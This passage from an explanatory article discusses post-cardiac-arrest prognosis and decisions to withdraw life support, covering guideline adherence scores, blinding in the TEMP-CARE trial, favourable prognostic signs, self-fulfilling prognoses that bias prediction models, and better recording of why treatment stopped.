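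Timing was less of a problem, since doctors took a median of 87 hours to reach a poor prognosis before the change and 88 hours after it. So waiting that long did not by itself ensure that they had enough evidence, and a practical obstacle such as a slow laboratory may explain part of the shortfall.

The improvement is encouraging, but the study was small, and better documentation does not necessarily mean fewer mistaken withdrawals. An extra test gives doctors another chance to find a second sign in any patient, including patients who would recover. To judge the effect on patients, researchers would have to check whether doctors continued treating those who still had fewer than two signs.

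Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*, scored adherence from 0 to 7 by counting how many of seven parts of the guideline doctors had followed. A hospital could use a similar score to check its own practice. It should also separately count the withdrawals that went ahead without two signs, because a good average score can hide them.

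### Separating the forecast from the decision

In TEMP-CARE, the doctor who makes the 72-hour prognosis does not know which treatment the patient received. According to the protocol, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, this doctor gives no recommendation about withdrawal. The treating doctors decide about withdrawal, with the relatives where the law requires it. The trial counts brain death as a death, not a withdrawal, which makes its records easier to interpret than most.

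Blinding the doctor to treatment protects the comparison between treatments, because a doctor who believes in cooling devices cannot give a more hopeful forecast to patients who had one. Blinding does not prevent self-fulfilling prognoses, since the doctor still knows the test results and the treating team still acts on the forecast. If an EEG pattern is less ominous than doctors think, patients who have it will have care withdrawn and die in both arms of the trial.

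Researchers could adapt the arrangement to test a model by hiding its forecast from both the treating team and the doctor making the prognosis. The forecast could then not influence withdrawals of care, but withdrawals for related reasons could still make the model look too accurate. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, a study linked to TEMP-CARE, will benefit from the rule against withdrawing care in the first 72 hours for a poor neurological prognosis alone, because more patients will live long enough to show whether an early prediction was wrong.

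### Looking for good signs

Older guidelines concentrated on predicting poor outcomes, but the 2025 American and European guidelines also include signs of a good one. The American Heart Association says that doctors may reasonably treat two findings as favorable: the patient pulls a limb away from pain or responds better than that, or has a normal level of neuron-specific enolase. It calls both recommendations weak. Preserved pupil or corneal reflexes are not useful for predicting a good outcome, because many patients who have them still do badly.

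Signs that predict a good outcome are most valuable for patients with an indeterminate prognosis. Without them, a doctor knows only that there is not enough evidence to predict a poor outcome, and a family may take this to mean that bad news is still coming. A good sign gives both the doctor and the family a positive reason to continue treatment.

Doctors may mistake the absence of a good sign for a bad sign. In the studies that the American guideline reviews, the movement test identified 12 to 79% of the patients who later did well, so many recover without moving in the test. These figures may be too high. If doctors withdraw life support more often from patients who do not move, some who would have recovered die, and the test appears to identify a larger share of recoveries.

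For patients with no clear signs of a good or poor outcome, the American guideline lists continued observation and repeated testing as an option, a weaker endorsement than the European recommendation. It recommends that doctors talk with families early and often about what remains uncertain, since poor communication may contribute to premature withdrawal.

### Recording why treatment stopped

Most methods for building and testing models depend on information that hospitals rarely record in a usable form. For each withdrawal, hospitals could briefly record the time of the decision, the main reason for it, the test results available by then, and whether the patient had refused life-sustaining treatment in advance. Researchers could then distinguish deaths after a withdrawal based on a prognosis from deaths after a patient's own refusal, and identify which patients met the guideline criteria.

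The records would also help hospitals review how they withdraw care. Nina Massad, who led the Florida study of the ICH score, suggests regular audits and a "prognostic pause" before any withdrawal. Alkhachroum thinks models that predict withdrawal could help with audits, for example by showing that a hospital withdraws care unusually early or gives too much weight to age. He opposes using them for individual patients because they predict what doctors are likely to do rather than what doctors should do.

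The stated reason for withdrawing care can leave out the forecast that influenced the decision. A doctor may write "patient's wishes" when the family accepted a pessimistic forecast and then concluded that the patient would not have wanted to go on. The entry should therefore include the forecast the family heard and its source, including any score, app or model the doctor consulted.
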